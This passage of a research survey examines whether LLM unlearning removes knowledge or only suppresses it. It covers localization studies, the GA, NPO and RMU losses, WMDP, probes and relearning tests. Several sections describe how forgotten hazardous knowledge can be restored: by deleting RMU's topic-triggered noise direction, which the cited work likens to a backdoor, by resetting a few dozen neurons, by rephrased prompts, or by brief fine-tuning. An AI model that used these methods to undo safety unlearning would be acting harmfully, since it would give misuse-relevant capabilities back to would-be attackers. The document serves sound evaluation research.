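### Experiments where the location is known

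In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested whether localization fails only because current methods find the wrong place. They used questions and answers about fictitious authors, with a tenth of the data as the forget set. They worked with *value vectors*, the vectors whose weighted sum is an MLP's output.

Three existing localization methods each ranked the value vectors by relevance to the forget set, and unlearning then changed only the top 10%. In both of the 7–8 billion parameter models tested, changing a random 10% gave a better retain–forget trade-off than any of the three methods. In OLMo2-7B, for example, the area under the trade-off curve was 0.582 for random vectors and between 0.508 and 0.542 for the top-ranked ones.

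Next, they set up a test in which they knew the location for certain. They trained a model on the retain set alone, then taught it the forget set by changing only a random 10% of its value vectors. Finally, they unlearned the forget set by changing either only those vectors or only a different random 10%. Knowing the true location gave no measurable advantage. Across four unlearning methods and two models, every difference had a p-value above 0.3. With one common method, the area under the curve in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.619 for the true location and 0.625 for the wrong one.

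This is strong evidence that a developer doesn't need the right location to get a good trade-off, but much weaker evidence about removal. In the runs that used the wrong location, the vectors that stored the knowledge about the authors never changed, so the other vectors must have changed to cancel them out. The design of these runs therefore guaranteed suppression rather than removal, yet they did as well on the trade-off curve as runs that changed the true location. To tell suppression from removal, researchers would have to measure how easily the knowledge comes back.

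Localization methods are hard to judge because nobody knows where a piece of knowledge is truly stored in a model trained in the ordinary way. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) point out in *LACUNA* that it is circular to check a localization method against an attribution method, which scores each part of a network by its contribution to an output. Agreement between the two methods doesn't show that either is right.

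LACUNA avoids the problem by fixing the location before the model is trained on the data. Boglioni and colleagues divided 1,200 profiles of invented people, with details such as email addresses and phone numbers, into six groups. They assigned each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. During continued pre-training, text about a group's profiles could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change any weight. Models did not reliably memorize the profiles when each group had only 1% or 2% of the weights. Three groups then became the forget set and the other three the retain set.

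To measure localization, they scored each weight by how unlearning had changed it. They then calculated the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the forget groups scored higher than one from elsewhere. A method that ignored location would get 0.5 and a perfectly precise one 1.0. The methods they compared were AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME; MemFlex, which uses gradients to choose parts of the network; SimNPO, which trains without any localization; and OracleGrad, a simple method that they told exactly which weights to change. These are the results for email addresses in the model with 1 billion parameters:

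| Method | Forget set still recalled | Retain set recalled | Localization score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 100% | 0.515 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6% | 100% | 0.915 |

Across all four kinds of personal data and both model sizes, no existing method scored above 0.516. OracleGrad scored high by design because it could change only the right weights, so its other results are more informative. In the 7-billion-parameter model, SimNPO lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 25 to 31 points, while OracleGrad never lowered them by more than 1.5. After MemFlex, the same model recalled as little of the forgotten email addresses and as much of the retained data as it did after OracleGrad. But the average probability it gave to the retained answers had fallen to almost zero, compared with 99.9% after OracleGrad.

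Boglioni and colleagues also tried to recover the forgotten data by fine-tuning each unlearned model on other people's details and then asking for each forgotten detail 200 times. For email addresses, OracleGrad leaked the fewest profiles, while AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked many. But SimNPO resisted recovery as well as OracleGrad did for phone numbers and driver's license numbers, even though it barely targeted the right weights.

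Boglioni and colleagues conclude that precise targeting can make unlearning more robust. That is plausible, but unlike the other methods, OracleGrad was also confined to about 15% of the available weights, and this restriction alone might have made the unlearning more robust. Lee and colleagues controlled for this by using a random region of the same size, and the true location no longer had an advantage, although they compared trade-offs rather than recovery. The missing experiment is to unlearn in the true location in one model and in a random location of equal size in another, then attack both.

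Both experiments also made knowledge more local than ordinary training would. Boglioni and colleagues accept that ordinary models may not store memories so locally, and suggest confining sensitive data to chosen weights during training instead.

### Targeting the stage where a model looks up facts

A located component can also be just one stage in recalling a fact. When a model answers a question about an athlete, it seems to work in two steps. Some MLP layers look up facts about the athlete, such as their sport, and add them to the residual stream. Later components then extract the requested fact and turn it into an answer. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that causal tracing and similar methods favor the extraction components because these affect the output most directly. Editing those components would leave the fact in the residual stream, where the model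 could still use it to answer another form of the question.

They tested this on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using athletes who play baseball, basketball or football. They trained a *probe*, a simple classifier, to predict each athlete's sport from the activations at each layer, and took the lookup stage to be the layers where the probe's accuracy climbs quickly. They then fine-tuned the model to give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, changing only the chosen parts. The lookup, tracing and random versions could all change the same number of parameters, so differences between them can't be due to that number.

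The main results were:

- **Change of format.** When Guo and colleagues turned the questions into multiple choice, only the edits to the lookup stage carried over well. They produced the new answer over 40% more often than edits in any other location.
- **Recovery.** Retraining on the true sports of half the edited athletes brought back as much as 63% of the forgotten information about the other half after edits guided by causal tracing. After edits to the lookup stage, it brought back about 20%.
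- **Traces inside the model.** After edits guided by tracing, probes could still read the original sport from early layers with almost 100% accuracy. They could read it least well after edits to the lookup stage.

Guo and colleagues present this as a reply to Hase and colleagues, but the two studies largely agree about causal tracing. Guo and colleagues also found that edits guided by it often did no better than changing the whole model. Lee and colleagues' result doesn't contradict Guo and colleagues' either, because Lee and colleagues compared two regions that were each scattered at random through the model. Each region contained parts of every stage, so the comparison couldn't show whether the stage matters.

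The advantage was narrower on other tasks. When Guo and colleagues changed the sport of *every* player of one sport to golf, edits in most locations worked about equally well. On a broader set of facts, the lookup edits again held up best when the wording or format changed, but retraining recovered little after edits in any location, so the retraining test couldn't distinguish the methods. The evidence on recovery therefore comes from one small, unusually tidy set of facts.

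In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) identified parameter vectors that encode particular concepts and found that directly disabling those vectors removed the associated knowledge. This offers some support for the idea that locating knowledge helps to remove it.

### Locating a hazardous capability

Hazardous capabilities are broader targets than single facts. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (Das and Roy, 2026) treats their separability as a set of hypotheses to test. *Causal sparsity* is the hypothesis that a small share of the model's components has a disproportionate effect on the capability. *Geometric separability* is the hypothesis that the capability uses few directions in the activations, and that these overlap little with the directions other abilities use. The paper also specifies what would count against each hypothesis,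 such as finding that no small set of components has much effect.

LOCUS takes pairs of questions on the same topic, one hazardous and one harmless, and swaps activations between them one component at a time. A component scores highly if inserting its harmless activation hurts performance on the hazardous question, which tests necessity, and if inserting its hazardous activation helps performance on the harmless question, which tests sufficiency. Within the best-scoring components, LOCUS deletes the directions that separate hazardous questions from harmless ones, except for the parts that overlap with ordinary abilities. It then runs a short round of unlearning that changes about 1% of the weights in those components.

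On Qwen3-8B, LOCUS lowered average accuracy on WMDP's biology, cybersecurity and chemistry questions from 62.1% to 38.9%, where guessing gives 25%. The model kept 95.8% of its performance on five general tests. Training the whole model to raise its error on hazardous data lowered WMDP accuracy about as far, to 39.8%, but kept only 87.4% of general performance. Unlearning only biology with LOCUS reduced the biology score from 64.8% to 37.8%, while the cybersecurity and chemistry scores each fell by less than one point. However, none of the general tests measures ordinary biology separately, where collateral damage is most likely.

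The evidence for causal sparsity is mixed. The top 20% of components accounted for 47 to 58% of the total causal effect, depending on the model. Das and Roy compare this with the 20% expected if every component mattered equally, but the absolute values of random numbers from a normal distribution would also exceed that baseline, with the top fifth accounting for 44% of the total. A comparison with random components is better evidence. When LOCUS intervened on only a few components, it generally lowered WMDP accuracy much more than interventions on random sets of the same size did, but the gap shrank as the number of components grew.

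For geometric separability, Das and Roy measure the overlap between the hazardous directions and those that ordinary tasks use:

$$\Omega = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\cos^2\theta_i$$

Here $r$ is the number of hazardous directions, and the $\theta_i$ are the angles between the two sets of directions. An overlap of 0 means that the sets are at right angles, and 1 means that ordinary tasks use all the hazardous directions. The measured overlaps were between 0.19 and 0.32, equivalent to a typical angle of about 60 degrees. Das and Roy reasonably call this partial separation, but random directions would overlap by less than 0.02, because they used at most 64 directions for ordinary tasks and Qwen3-8B's activations at these points have 4,096 dimensions. The hazardous capability and ordinary abilities therefore share much more than crowding alone would explain.

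LOCUS protects ordinary abilities by leaving the shared parts alone, which may be one reason the capability comes back. Das and Roy fine-tuned the unlearned Qwen3-8B on 100 held-out biology questions. After 100 training steps, its biology score had risen from 37.8% to 58.4%, about three-quarters of the way back to the original. The model unlearned across all its weights recovered almost completely, to 64.5%. So localization slowed recovery in this test, but most of the capability still returned quickly.

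### Maps that go out of date

Unlearning is a form of training, and training can change which parts of a model a task depends on. A developer who locates a capability, freezes everything else and starts training is therefore relying on a location that may be out of date. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B and repeatedly measured which components each task depended on, and how strongly. These circuits shifted substantially, even for tasks the models had already mastered, and the attention components shifted much more than the MLPs.

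On arithmetic, training only the 800 components that the original map marked as important worked better than training the whole model, but training 800 random components worked about as well. Chen and colleagues conclude that the benefit came from training fewer components, and that the map added almost nothing. Choosing components with the map did beat choosing them at random when they made the circuit larger.

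They expected maps to last longer for factual knowledge, which depends more on the MLPs, which change more slowly. They compared two unlearning targets, hazardous biology and *induction* (continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the prompt).

| Target | Components trained | Accuracy on target | Accuracy on retained task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | All | 31.5% | 46.7% |
| Hazardous biology | Random | 28.4% | 44.1% |
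| Hazardous biology | Located | 26.4% | 45.7% |
| Induction | All | 12.7% | 32.4% |
| Induction | Random | 4.8% | 35.9% |
| Induction | Located | 4.5% | 36.7% |

The located components outperformed random ones by about two points on both measures for biology, and by less than one point on each for induction. Chen and colleagues call the apparent success of localization on knowledge tasks an "illusion of effectiveness", because it depends on circuits that happen to move slowly. That seems too harsh for a developer who only wants to remove knowledge, since a map that stays roughly accurate is still useful. The small gain over random choice is a larger problem.

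Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned the whole model on arithmetic, located the important components in the result, and then trained only those components in the original model. This worked substantially better than training the components located before fine-tuning, on both the target task and the retained one. But the developer has to do the full training first, so a practical version would need some way to predict where the circuit will move.

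## What unlearning changes inside a model

Most unlearning methods train the model further on a forget set and a retain set, without trying to locate the unwanted knowledge. The training algorithm determines which weights change, and it tends to make whatever small change lowers the loss. The usual losses measure the model's outputs or its activations at one layer, not how much information the weights still hold. Researchers who have looked inside unlearned models have mostly found the knowledge still there, along with some change that keeps the model from using it.

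### Three losses

*Gradient ascent* trains the model to be worse at predicting the forget set. Let $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the text $y$ after the prompt $x$. The version with a retain term, often called GradDiff, minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

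The first term has no lower limit, so even when a forget text is already very improbable, training can still lower the loss by making it more improbable. This keeps changing weights that other abilities depend on. In Ilharco and colleagues' CLIP experiment, which had no retain term, this severely damaged other abilities.

*Negative preference optimization* (NPO) adds a brake. It compares the model with the original weights $\theta_0$ and minimizes

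$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\Big[\log\big(1+r^{\beta}\big)\Big],\qquad r=\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}$$

usually with a retain term as well. This loss can't fall below zero. Its gradient for each text is the gradient ascent one multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, which is 1 at the start and shrinks as the text becomes less likely. Take a 20-token answer and $\beta=0.1$. Once every token has become three times less likely, $r$ is $3^{-20}$ and the multiplier has dropped to 0.2. NPO therefore largely stops training on a text that the model no longer produces. This protects other abilities, but it also means that training can stop while the weights still hold the information. A common variant, SimNPO, drops the comparison with the original model.

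*Representation misdirection* (RMU) works on activations instead of outputs. It comes from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, who first named it CUT. Before training, the developer picks a layer $\ell$, a random unit direction $u$ and a large number $c$. With $a_\ell(x;\theta)$ for the activation at that layer, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RMU}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\lVert a_\ell(x;\theta)-c\,u\rVert^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\lVert a_\ell(x;\theta)-a_\ell(x;\theta_0)\rVert^2$$

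The first term pushes the activations on hazardous text toward one meaningless vector, and the second keeps the activations on other text close to their original values. If the first term reached zero, the later layers would receive the same input for every hazardous question. But the loss depends only on activations at layer $\ell$, so no gradient reaches the weights in later layers. In Zephyr-7B, a 32-layer model often used to study RMU, the target is the input to layer 8, so about three quarters of the layers keep their original weights and any facts stored in them. RMU can only change the input that these layers receive.

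### WMDP and the results of 2024

Research on removing hazardous knowledge had no public test until Li and colleagues released the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which cost more than $200,000 to develop. It originally had 4,157 four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, and was later cut to 3,668. Publishing a test of real weapons knowledge would have helped attackers, so the questions cover precursors to that knowledge, closely related topics, or components of it. At least two experts from different organizations checked each question.

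WMDP's design assumes separability. Li and colleagues sorted biology into general knowledge to keep, expert-level knowledge such as advanced virology to remove, and weapons knowledge that should become unreachable once the expert-level knowledge is gone. They chose mostly offensive topics because removing defensive ones, such as biosafety protocols, would hurt legitimate users. They accepted that unlearning makes a model less capable in dual-use fields, and proposed that companies give approved virologists and security professionals the unrestricted model.

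In the first tests, Li and colleagues' method substantially lowered WMDP scores while mostly preserving performance on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. Neither adversarial prompts nor linear probes recovered the knowledge. They concluded that unlearning might be a concrete way to reduce misuse, mainly for companies that keep their weights private and worry about jailbreaks or customers fine-tuning the model.

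They also argued that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help with misuse. That inference is reasonable for a model nobody has trained against the test. After unlearning, a low score is much weaker evidence of missing knowledge, because anything that stops the model from picking the right letter will produce one. The test also measures facts rather than skills, but *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* argues that removing information could remove most skills too, since writing Python, for example, requires knowing its syntax.

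### Noise triggered by the topic

On hazardous prompts, the activations of Zephyr-7B before and after RMU begin to differ sharply at layer 8. There, the unlearned model adds a large meaningless vector to its residual stream, which makes its activation vectors much longer. The model then produces gibberish, and some answers consist mostly of the word "The" and blank lines.

Averaging the difference between the two versions over many hazardous prompts estimates the noise direction. Deleting that one direction from the unlearned model's activations makes its answers coherent again. It also restores about 71% of the accuracy lost on WMDP's biology questions and about 45% of that lost on cybersecurity.

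Deleting the noise direction can undo so much because the noise shrinks the ordinary activation without erasing it. Suppose the noise is ten times as long as the ordinary activation and at right angles to it. The model rescales the stream to a standard length before each layer, which shrinks the ordinary part to $1/\sqrt{1+10^2}$, or about a tenth of its usual size. This signal is too faint for the later layers to work with. Deleting the noise direction restores it to full size with almost no loss, because a random direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions contains on average only 1/4,096 of the signal's squared length.

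The unrecovered accuracy might reflect real removal. RMU redirects the output of neurons that fire on hazardous text toward the noise, so those neurons may no longer contribute what they used to. But preliminary checks of this explanation were inconclusive, and deleting one averaged direction may not undo all the disruption. The remaining gap, 29% in biology and 55% in cybersecurity, is therefore better read as a rough upper bound on how much was removed than as a measurement of it.

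This mechanism also explains why RMU lowers scores on general tests so little. The model only needs to recognize that a text is about a hazardous topic, which is much easier than separating hazardous knowledge from the ordinary knowledge it overlaps with. A good trade-off curve for RMU is therefore evidence that the topic is separable, but only weak evidence about whether the knowledge is. RMU is likely to do the most harm on harmless questions that resemble hazardous ones, and a broad test like MMLU contains few of these.

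### Two ways to hide an answer

In work for the Anthropic Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap looked for mechanisms like this in 23 public checkpoints (saved copies of models) that researchers had trained to forget WMDP's cybersecurity material. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), gives the study's main figures.

On the usual test, the model chooses A, B, C or D, and some checkpoints scored little better than guessing. Shone and Dunlap began by regrading the 1,987 questions without the letters, comparing the probabilities that the model gave to the text of each answer. In 14 of the 23 checkpoints, the model still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions it had answered correctly before unlearning.

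Shone and Dunlap found two main mechanisms inside the models. In one, text about cybersecurity triggers a disruption of the rest of the calculation. They liken this to a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular input switches on, and RMU's noise fits that description. The methods that looked most successful on the usual test seem to work this way. On cybersecurity questions, unlearning shifts the activations in a common direction. When Shone and Dunlap deleted that direction in models from two methods, K-FADE and CUT (presumably Li and colleagues' method under its first name), the share of questions on which the correct answer ranked first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%.

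The other mechanism is a block near the output. 凤凰网 lists four methods that produce it: gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR, which its designers built to withstand later tampering. In these models the answer seems to form about halfway through the layers, and the last layers then suppress it. They do this with neurons that were already active on all kinds of text. Unlearning makes these neurons 3 to 50 times more active, or several hundred times in TAR. This is unsurprising for gradient ascent and NPO, because their losses fall when the model gives a text a lower probability, and changing the last few layers is a direct way to do that.

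In several checkpoints, resetting a few dozen of each model's roughly 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning was enough to make some suppressed answers rank first again. For 15 of the 18 facts they tested, Shone and Dunlap had to intervene on between 44 and 273 neurons to delete a single fact. If resetting a few dozen neurons can restore several answers, unlearning probably didn't delete those facts one by one. When Shone and Dunlap disabled the neurons behind the authorship of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges instead of Gabriel García Márquez. So a model that has really lost a fact may give a plausible wrong answer rather than gibberish.

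The other nine checkpoints may still have the knowledge, because a disruption triggered by the topic can also scramble the probabilities of the answer texts. For example, the K-FADE and CUT models ranked the right answer first less than half the time until Shone and Dunlap deleted the shared direction. The figure of 14 may also be too high, because a model can sometimes pick out the right answer text from general knowledge of computing. Testing a data-filtered model would show how often this happens.

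An earlier comparison gave more favorable results. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods on three model families. Accuracy based on the models' outputs correlated strongly with accuracy based on their logits, the raw scores behind the output probabilities. Jang and colleagues concluded that the format of unlearned models' answers was unlikely to be masking knowledge. This conflicts less with the 23-checkpoint study than it seems to, because one measure can be consistently higher than the other even when the two are strongly correlated.

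Jang and colleagues also found RMU and TAR robust to prompt attacks, while one attack raised the accuracy of a model unlearned with a third method, ELM, to 57.3%. But RMU suppresses much of its target knowledge through a single direction, and TAR leaves an answer readable in the middle layers. Both methods may therefore protect adequately against someone who can only type prompts but fail against someone who has the weights. Prompts alone can sometimes recover supposedly forgotten facts too. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* that rephrased questions did so in a controlled study at Microsoft Research.

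Hiding knowledge in these ways is different from ordinary refusal, which in many chat models is controlled by a single direction in the activations. Deleting that direction makes the model comply. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* looked for a refusal direction in checkpoints from six methods that had unlearned WMDP's biology material. It reports a clean one in only one checkpoint, from a variant of RMU, so a developer who looks only for refusals would miss most of the suppression. In that checkpoint, deleting the direction cut the refusal rate from 98% to 0%.

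### What the hidden states still contain

If an answer forms halfway through a model and a block stops it near the end, the layers in between should still contain the answer. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) explain mathematically how this can happen and test for it.

Let $S$ be the sensitive fact, such as a person's year of birth, and let $R$ be the model's last hidden state, a vector. A matrix $W$ turns $R$ into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model then picks an output token $Z$. Let $v$ be a direction in the space of hidden states. For each value of $S$, let $\mu_S$ be the average position of $R$ along $v$, so that different birth years have different averages. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance in $R$'s position along $v$ due to everything other than $S$.

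Suppose that moving $R$ by one unit along $v$ changes every token's score by the same amount, to within $\varepsilon$. The model converts scores to probabilities in a way that ignores any constant added to all of them, so a small $\varepsilon$ makes movement along $v$ nearly invisible in the output. Under some further assumptions, Reisizadeh and colleagues prove that

$$I(S;R)\ \ge\ \tfrac12\log\!\Big(1+\frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\Big),\qquad I(S;Z\mid C)\ \le\ \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S)$$

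Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much information one quantity carries about another, and $C$ is the text so far. $N$ is entropy power, a measure of spread that equals the variance for a normal distribution. If $\mu_S$ is normally distributed with variance 1, $\tau^2$ is 0.01 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the hidden state carries at least 3.3 bits about the fact, roughly enough to pick one of ten equally likely answers. The output token carries at most 0.00014 bits about the fact.

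The first bound depends on the layers that produce $R$, and the second on how the final matrix uses $R$. Training can therefore drive the leakage in the output to zero by adjusting the final matrix alone. The experiments matter more than the theorem, which proves that such a gap is possible but not that any real method creates one. The theorem also treats part of the hidden state as noise unrelated to the prompt, whereas in a transformer the prompt fully determines the hidden state.

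For each layer of an unlearned model, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a new output matrix to produce the forgotten answers from that layer's activations. They used part of the forget set for training and tested the matrix on questions from the rest. Li and colleagues had measured only their probes' multiple-choice accuracy, which falls if unlearning disturbs the ranking of a few tokens at a single position. A probe that writes out the answer can detect information that a multiple-choice test misses.

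The new probes recovered substantial information that models appeared to have forgotten on WMDP, TOFU (questions about fictitious authors) and MUSE (news articles and books). One MUSE question is about the year the television presenter Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party. The correct answer is 2005, but models unlearned with NPO, SimNPO and SAM answered 2004, 2000 and 2001, respectively. At layer 28, three layers before the last, the probe recovered 2005 from all three models.

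TOFU results are the most convincing for this purpose, because no one can infer the details of an invented author's life from general knowledge. On WMDP, a probe might recover some answers from ordinary biology that the developer wanted to keep, so the fair baseline is again a model trained on filtered data.

Reisizadeh and colleagues also turned the probes into a training method, PARS. The probes learn to extract the forgotten answers from several layers while the model learns to make them fail. The loss also keeps the usual terms for forgetting and retaining. On TOFU, PARS removed all leakage by one measure and reduced leakage in 64 sampled answers by 82.7%, and its general performance was similar to that of other methods. PARS seems to reduce the information that these probes can extract, although a different probe might find more.

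It is less clear that PARS leaves the model as if it had never learned the fact. On the O'Grady question, the model answered 2012, a plausible wrong year, but the probe at layer 28 produced a phrase about Silicon Valley "techies". If the hidden state had merely lacked the date, the probe would more likely have produced another year. One example can't settle this, but it suggests that the training scrambled that layer rather than removing only that fact. Further training also restores some of the knowledge, though less than it does after SAM.

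### Changes to the weights themselves

Hidden states show what a model computes for a particular prompt, but its knowledge is stored in the weights. Only a few studies have examined the weights directly. Two approaches stand out for reducing the knowledge stored there: disabling the parameters that hold a concept, and training a new network without that concept.

The evidence for the first approach comes from ConceptVectors, a benchmark that Hong and colleagues built from parameter vectors that each encode one concept. It scores an unlearning method by how much it changes those vectors as well as the model's outputs. Existing methods barely changed the vectors. They mostly kept the model from using them during inference, even when its answers suggested that the concept was gone. Disabling the vectors directly removed the knowledge and made the model harder to manipulate with adversarial prompts.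 However, concepts with such a clean vector may be unusually easy to remove, and it's hard to rule out further copies of the knowledge elsewhere in a large model.

Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, avoid this uncertainty by using networks small enough to interpret in full. These two-layer networks learn to evaluate logical formulas. A typical formula has 16 true-or-false inputs and is true if all four inputs in any one of several groups are true. Each group, or clause, stands for one concept. Some first-layer neurons detect particular clauses, others suppress false alarms, and researchers can read directly from the weights which clause each neuron encodes.

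They erased one clause with three methods, tuning each so that the network never recognized the target clause but still recognized the others. They then measured the cosine distance between the weights that encoded the clause before and after, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means at right angles. The distance was at most 0.002 after gradient ascent and at most 0.017 after subtracting a task vector. The network's outputs showed no trace of the clause, but its weights still encoded it almost perfectly, because a very small shift had been enough to push the network's response below the level needed to recognize the clause.

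Such a small shift is easy to reverse. When Kodama and colleagues trained the network only on the *other* clauses, the erased clause came back in 46% of cases after gradient ascent and 83% after the task vector. The weights moved almost exactly back along the line that erasure had taken, as if learning the remaining clauses restored the old encoding.

The third method was *distillation*, in which a student network learns to imitate the original on data that leaves out the target clause. The distance was about 1, so the student's weights did not resemble the original encoding. This alone doesn't prove removal, because a new network would probably arrange its weights differently even if it had learned the clause. The student's response to further training is better evidence. Neither training it on the other clauses nor training it on all the clauses together restored the target within the 60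 rounds allowed. The target returned only when Kodama and colleagues trained the student on that clause alone, which took a median of 17 rounds, compared with 7 after gradient ascent and 10 after the task vector.

They suggest that the student's weights had settled around the remaining clauses, leaving little room for another. This can't carry over directly to language models, which have far more capacity and whose facts aren't independent clauses. But the small network does show that a model's outputs can indicate complete forgetting when its weights have hardly changed. The method that avoided this trained a new network instead of editing the old weights. Doing the same for a large language model would bring back much of the expense that unlearning is supposed to save.

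## What relearning tests show about removal

A relearning test trains an unlearned model a little further and measures how much of the removed knowledge comes back. If the weights still hold the knowledge, a small change may be enough to undo whatever blocks it. If the knowledge is gone, the model has to learn it again, and it can't learn a fact that the new data neither contains nor implies. Fast recovery is therefore evidence that the knowledge was suppressed rather than removed, and the evidence is stronger when the recovered facts were absent from the new data.

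### Why the test needs a data-filtered model

Scores can rise after retraining even if the knowledge was completely removed. The extra training may teach related facts or just make the model better at multiple-choice questions. To measure this effect, researchers can give the same training to a model whose original training data was filtered to exclude that knowledge.

Take an invented example. A model scores 65% on a four-option test, where guessing gives 25%. Unlearning lowers its score to 25%, and retraining raises it to 57%. A data-filtered model reaches 35% after the same retraining. As shares of the original margin over chance, the two recoveries are

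$$\frac{57-25}{65-25}=80\%,\qquad \frac{35-25}{65-25}=25\%$$

A model that never had the knowledge regains a quarter of the margin, so only the difference between 80% and 25% is evidence that the unlearned model had kept some of it. If the unlearned model had also stopped at 35%, the test would have shown no sign of suppression.

Some studies divide the raw accuracies instead. In this example that gives 57/65, or 88% recovery, which makes the removal look less effective than 80% does. By the same measure, a model that only guesses scores 38% recovery.

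### Recovering facts that nobody retrained

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal in terms of what the weights would have been if the world were different. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, the original model's weights would differ slightly, but after true removal nobody should be able to tell from the weights which year was correct. With $Y$ as the answer, $\theta$ as the original weights and $U$ as the unlearning method, the condition is

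$$I(U(\theta);\,Y)=0$$

where $I$ is mutual information. It applies only to facts that a model couldn't work out from other knowledge.

Nobody can compute this quantity for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it with sets of independent facts. For example, knowing that Juan Carlos became king of Spain in 1975 doesn't help anyone guess when Pac-Man came out. They unlearned a set, retrained the model on four-fifths of it, and tested the model on the remaining fifth. Any knowledge it showed of that fifth must have survived unlearning in the weights.

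The tests covered three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B: gradient ascent with a retain term, RMU, and training on wrong answers. The facts were dates of twentieth-century events, general knowledge from MMLU, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. Each method had reduced accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5%, and the recovery rate was above 88% in every case.

The paper's abstract describes this as 88% of the accuracy before unlearning. The formula is slightly different:

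$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

Dividing by the retrained original's score is sensible because it accounts for any general benefit of the training. But the formula doesn't subtract chance. A rate of 88% means that 80% of the margin over chance came back if the original model scores 65%, but only 68% if it scores 40%. The 88% figure therefore somewhat overstates the recovery, though most of the knowledge still came back.

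Stronger unlearning didn't help much. When Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, retraining still recovered most of the dates. Developers therefore can't assume that accepting more damage to a model's other knowledge will ensure that the targeted information is removed rather than suppressed.

Their main experiments have no data-filtered model, which would have required pretraining a new model for each set of facts. The nearest substitute is a test on a fourth dataset, made up of invented people and birthdays. A model that had never seen any of the birthdays was trained on some of them and scored at most 31.2% on the rest, about six points above guessing. Real questions may be easier to guess. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, found that the right answer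 was the longest option in 11 of 21 WMDP cybersecurity questions whose scores rose after retraining, compared with 1 of 7 others. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that some of the apparent recovery is better guessing.

The main exception also came from the birthdays. When Deeb and Roger taught them to the model by fine-tuning and then tried to remove them by unlearning, the recovery rate stayed below 35%, little above chance, for two of the three methods, but RMU's was still high. Knowledge from late fine-tuning may be more superficial than knowledge from pretraining, and so easier to remove. One dataset isn't enough to establish this, but it is a reason for caution about results on TOFU's fictitious authors, whose details models also learn by fine-tuning.

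To check that the test detects suppression, Deeb and Roger built a model that hid knowledge by design. They taught it birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on some of these brought accuracy on the rest back up to 83%.

The test can still miss suppression. If a separate mechanism suppresses each fact, retraining on some facts may not restore the others. High recovery is therefore good evidence of suppression, while low recovery is weaker evidence of removal. The test also doesn't extend easily to skills such as programming, because researchers can't divide a skill into independent facts.

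### Comparisons with models that never learned the facts

Two studies do include the missing baseline. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, retrained several unlearned models on TOFU alongside a reference model that had never learned about the forgotten authors. They measured extraction strength, which is higher when a model can reproduce more of the forgotten answers. These are the results for Llama-3.2-1B:

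| Model | Before retraining | After retraining on the retain set | After retraining on both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.071 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.086 | 0.284 | 0.401 |
| Gradient ascent with retain term | 0.123 | 0.256 | 0.441 |
| NPO | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.331 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.742 |

Every unlearned model looks fairly close to the reference model before relearning, but none does afterwards. The reference model barely improved even when the new data included the forgotten answers, because the training was too short to teach them from scratch. The same training restored most of them in the model unlearned with RMU. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes a newer method that resisted relearning better than gradient ascent and NPO did on TOFU, but it also fell short of retraining without the forget data.

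*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) tested relearning in image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch. One forget set contained unusual photographs of airplanes. After unlearning, models recognized about half of them. Further training on photographs outside the forget set raised this to nearly 100% for many methods, while a model that had never seen the forget set stayed at about 50%.

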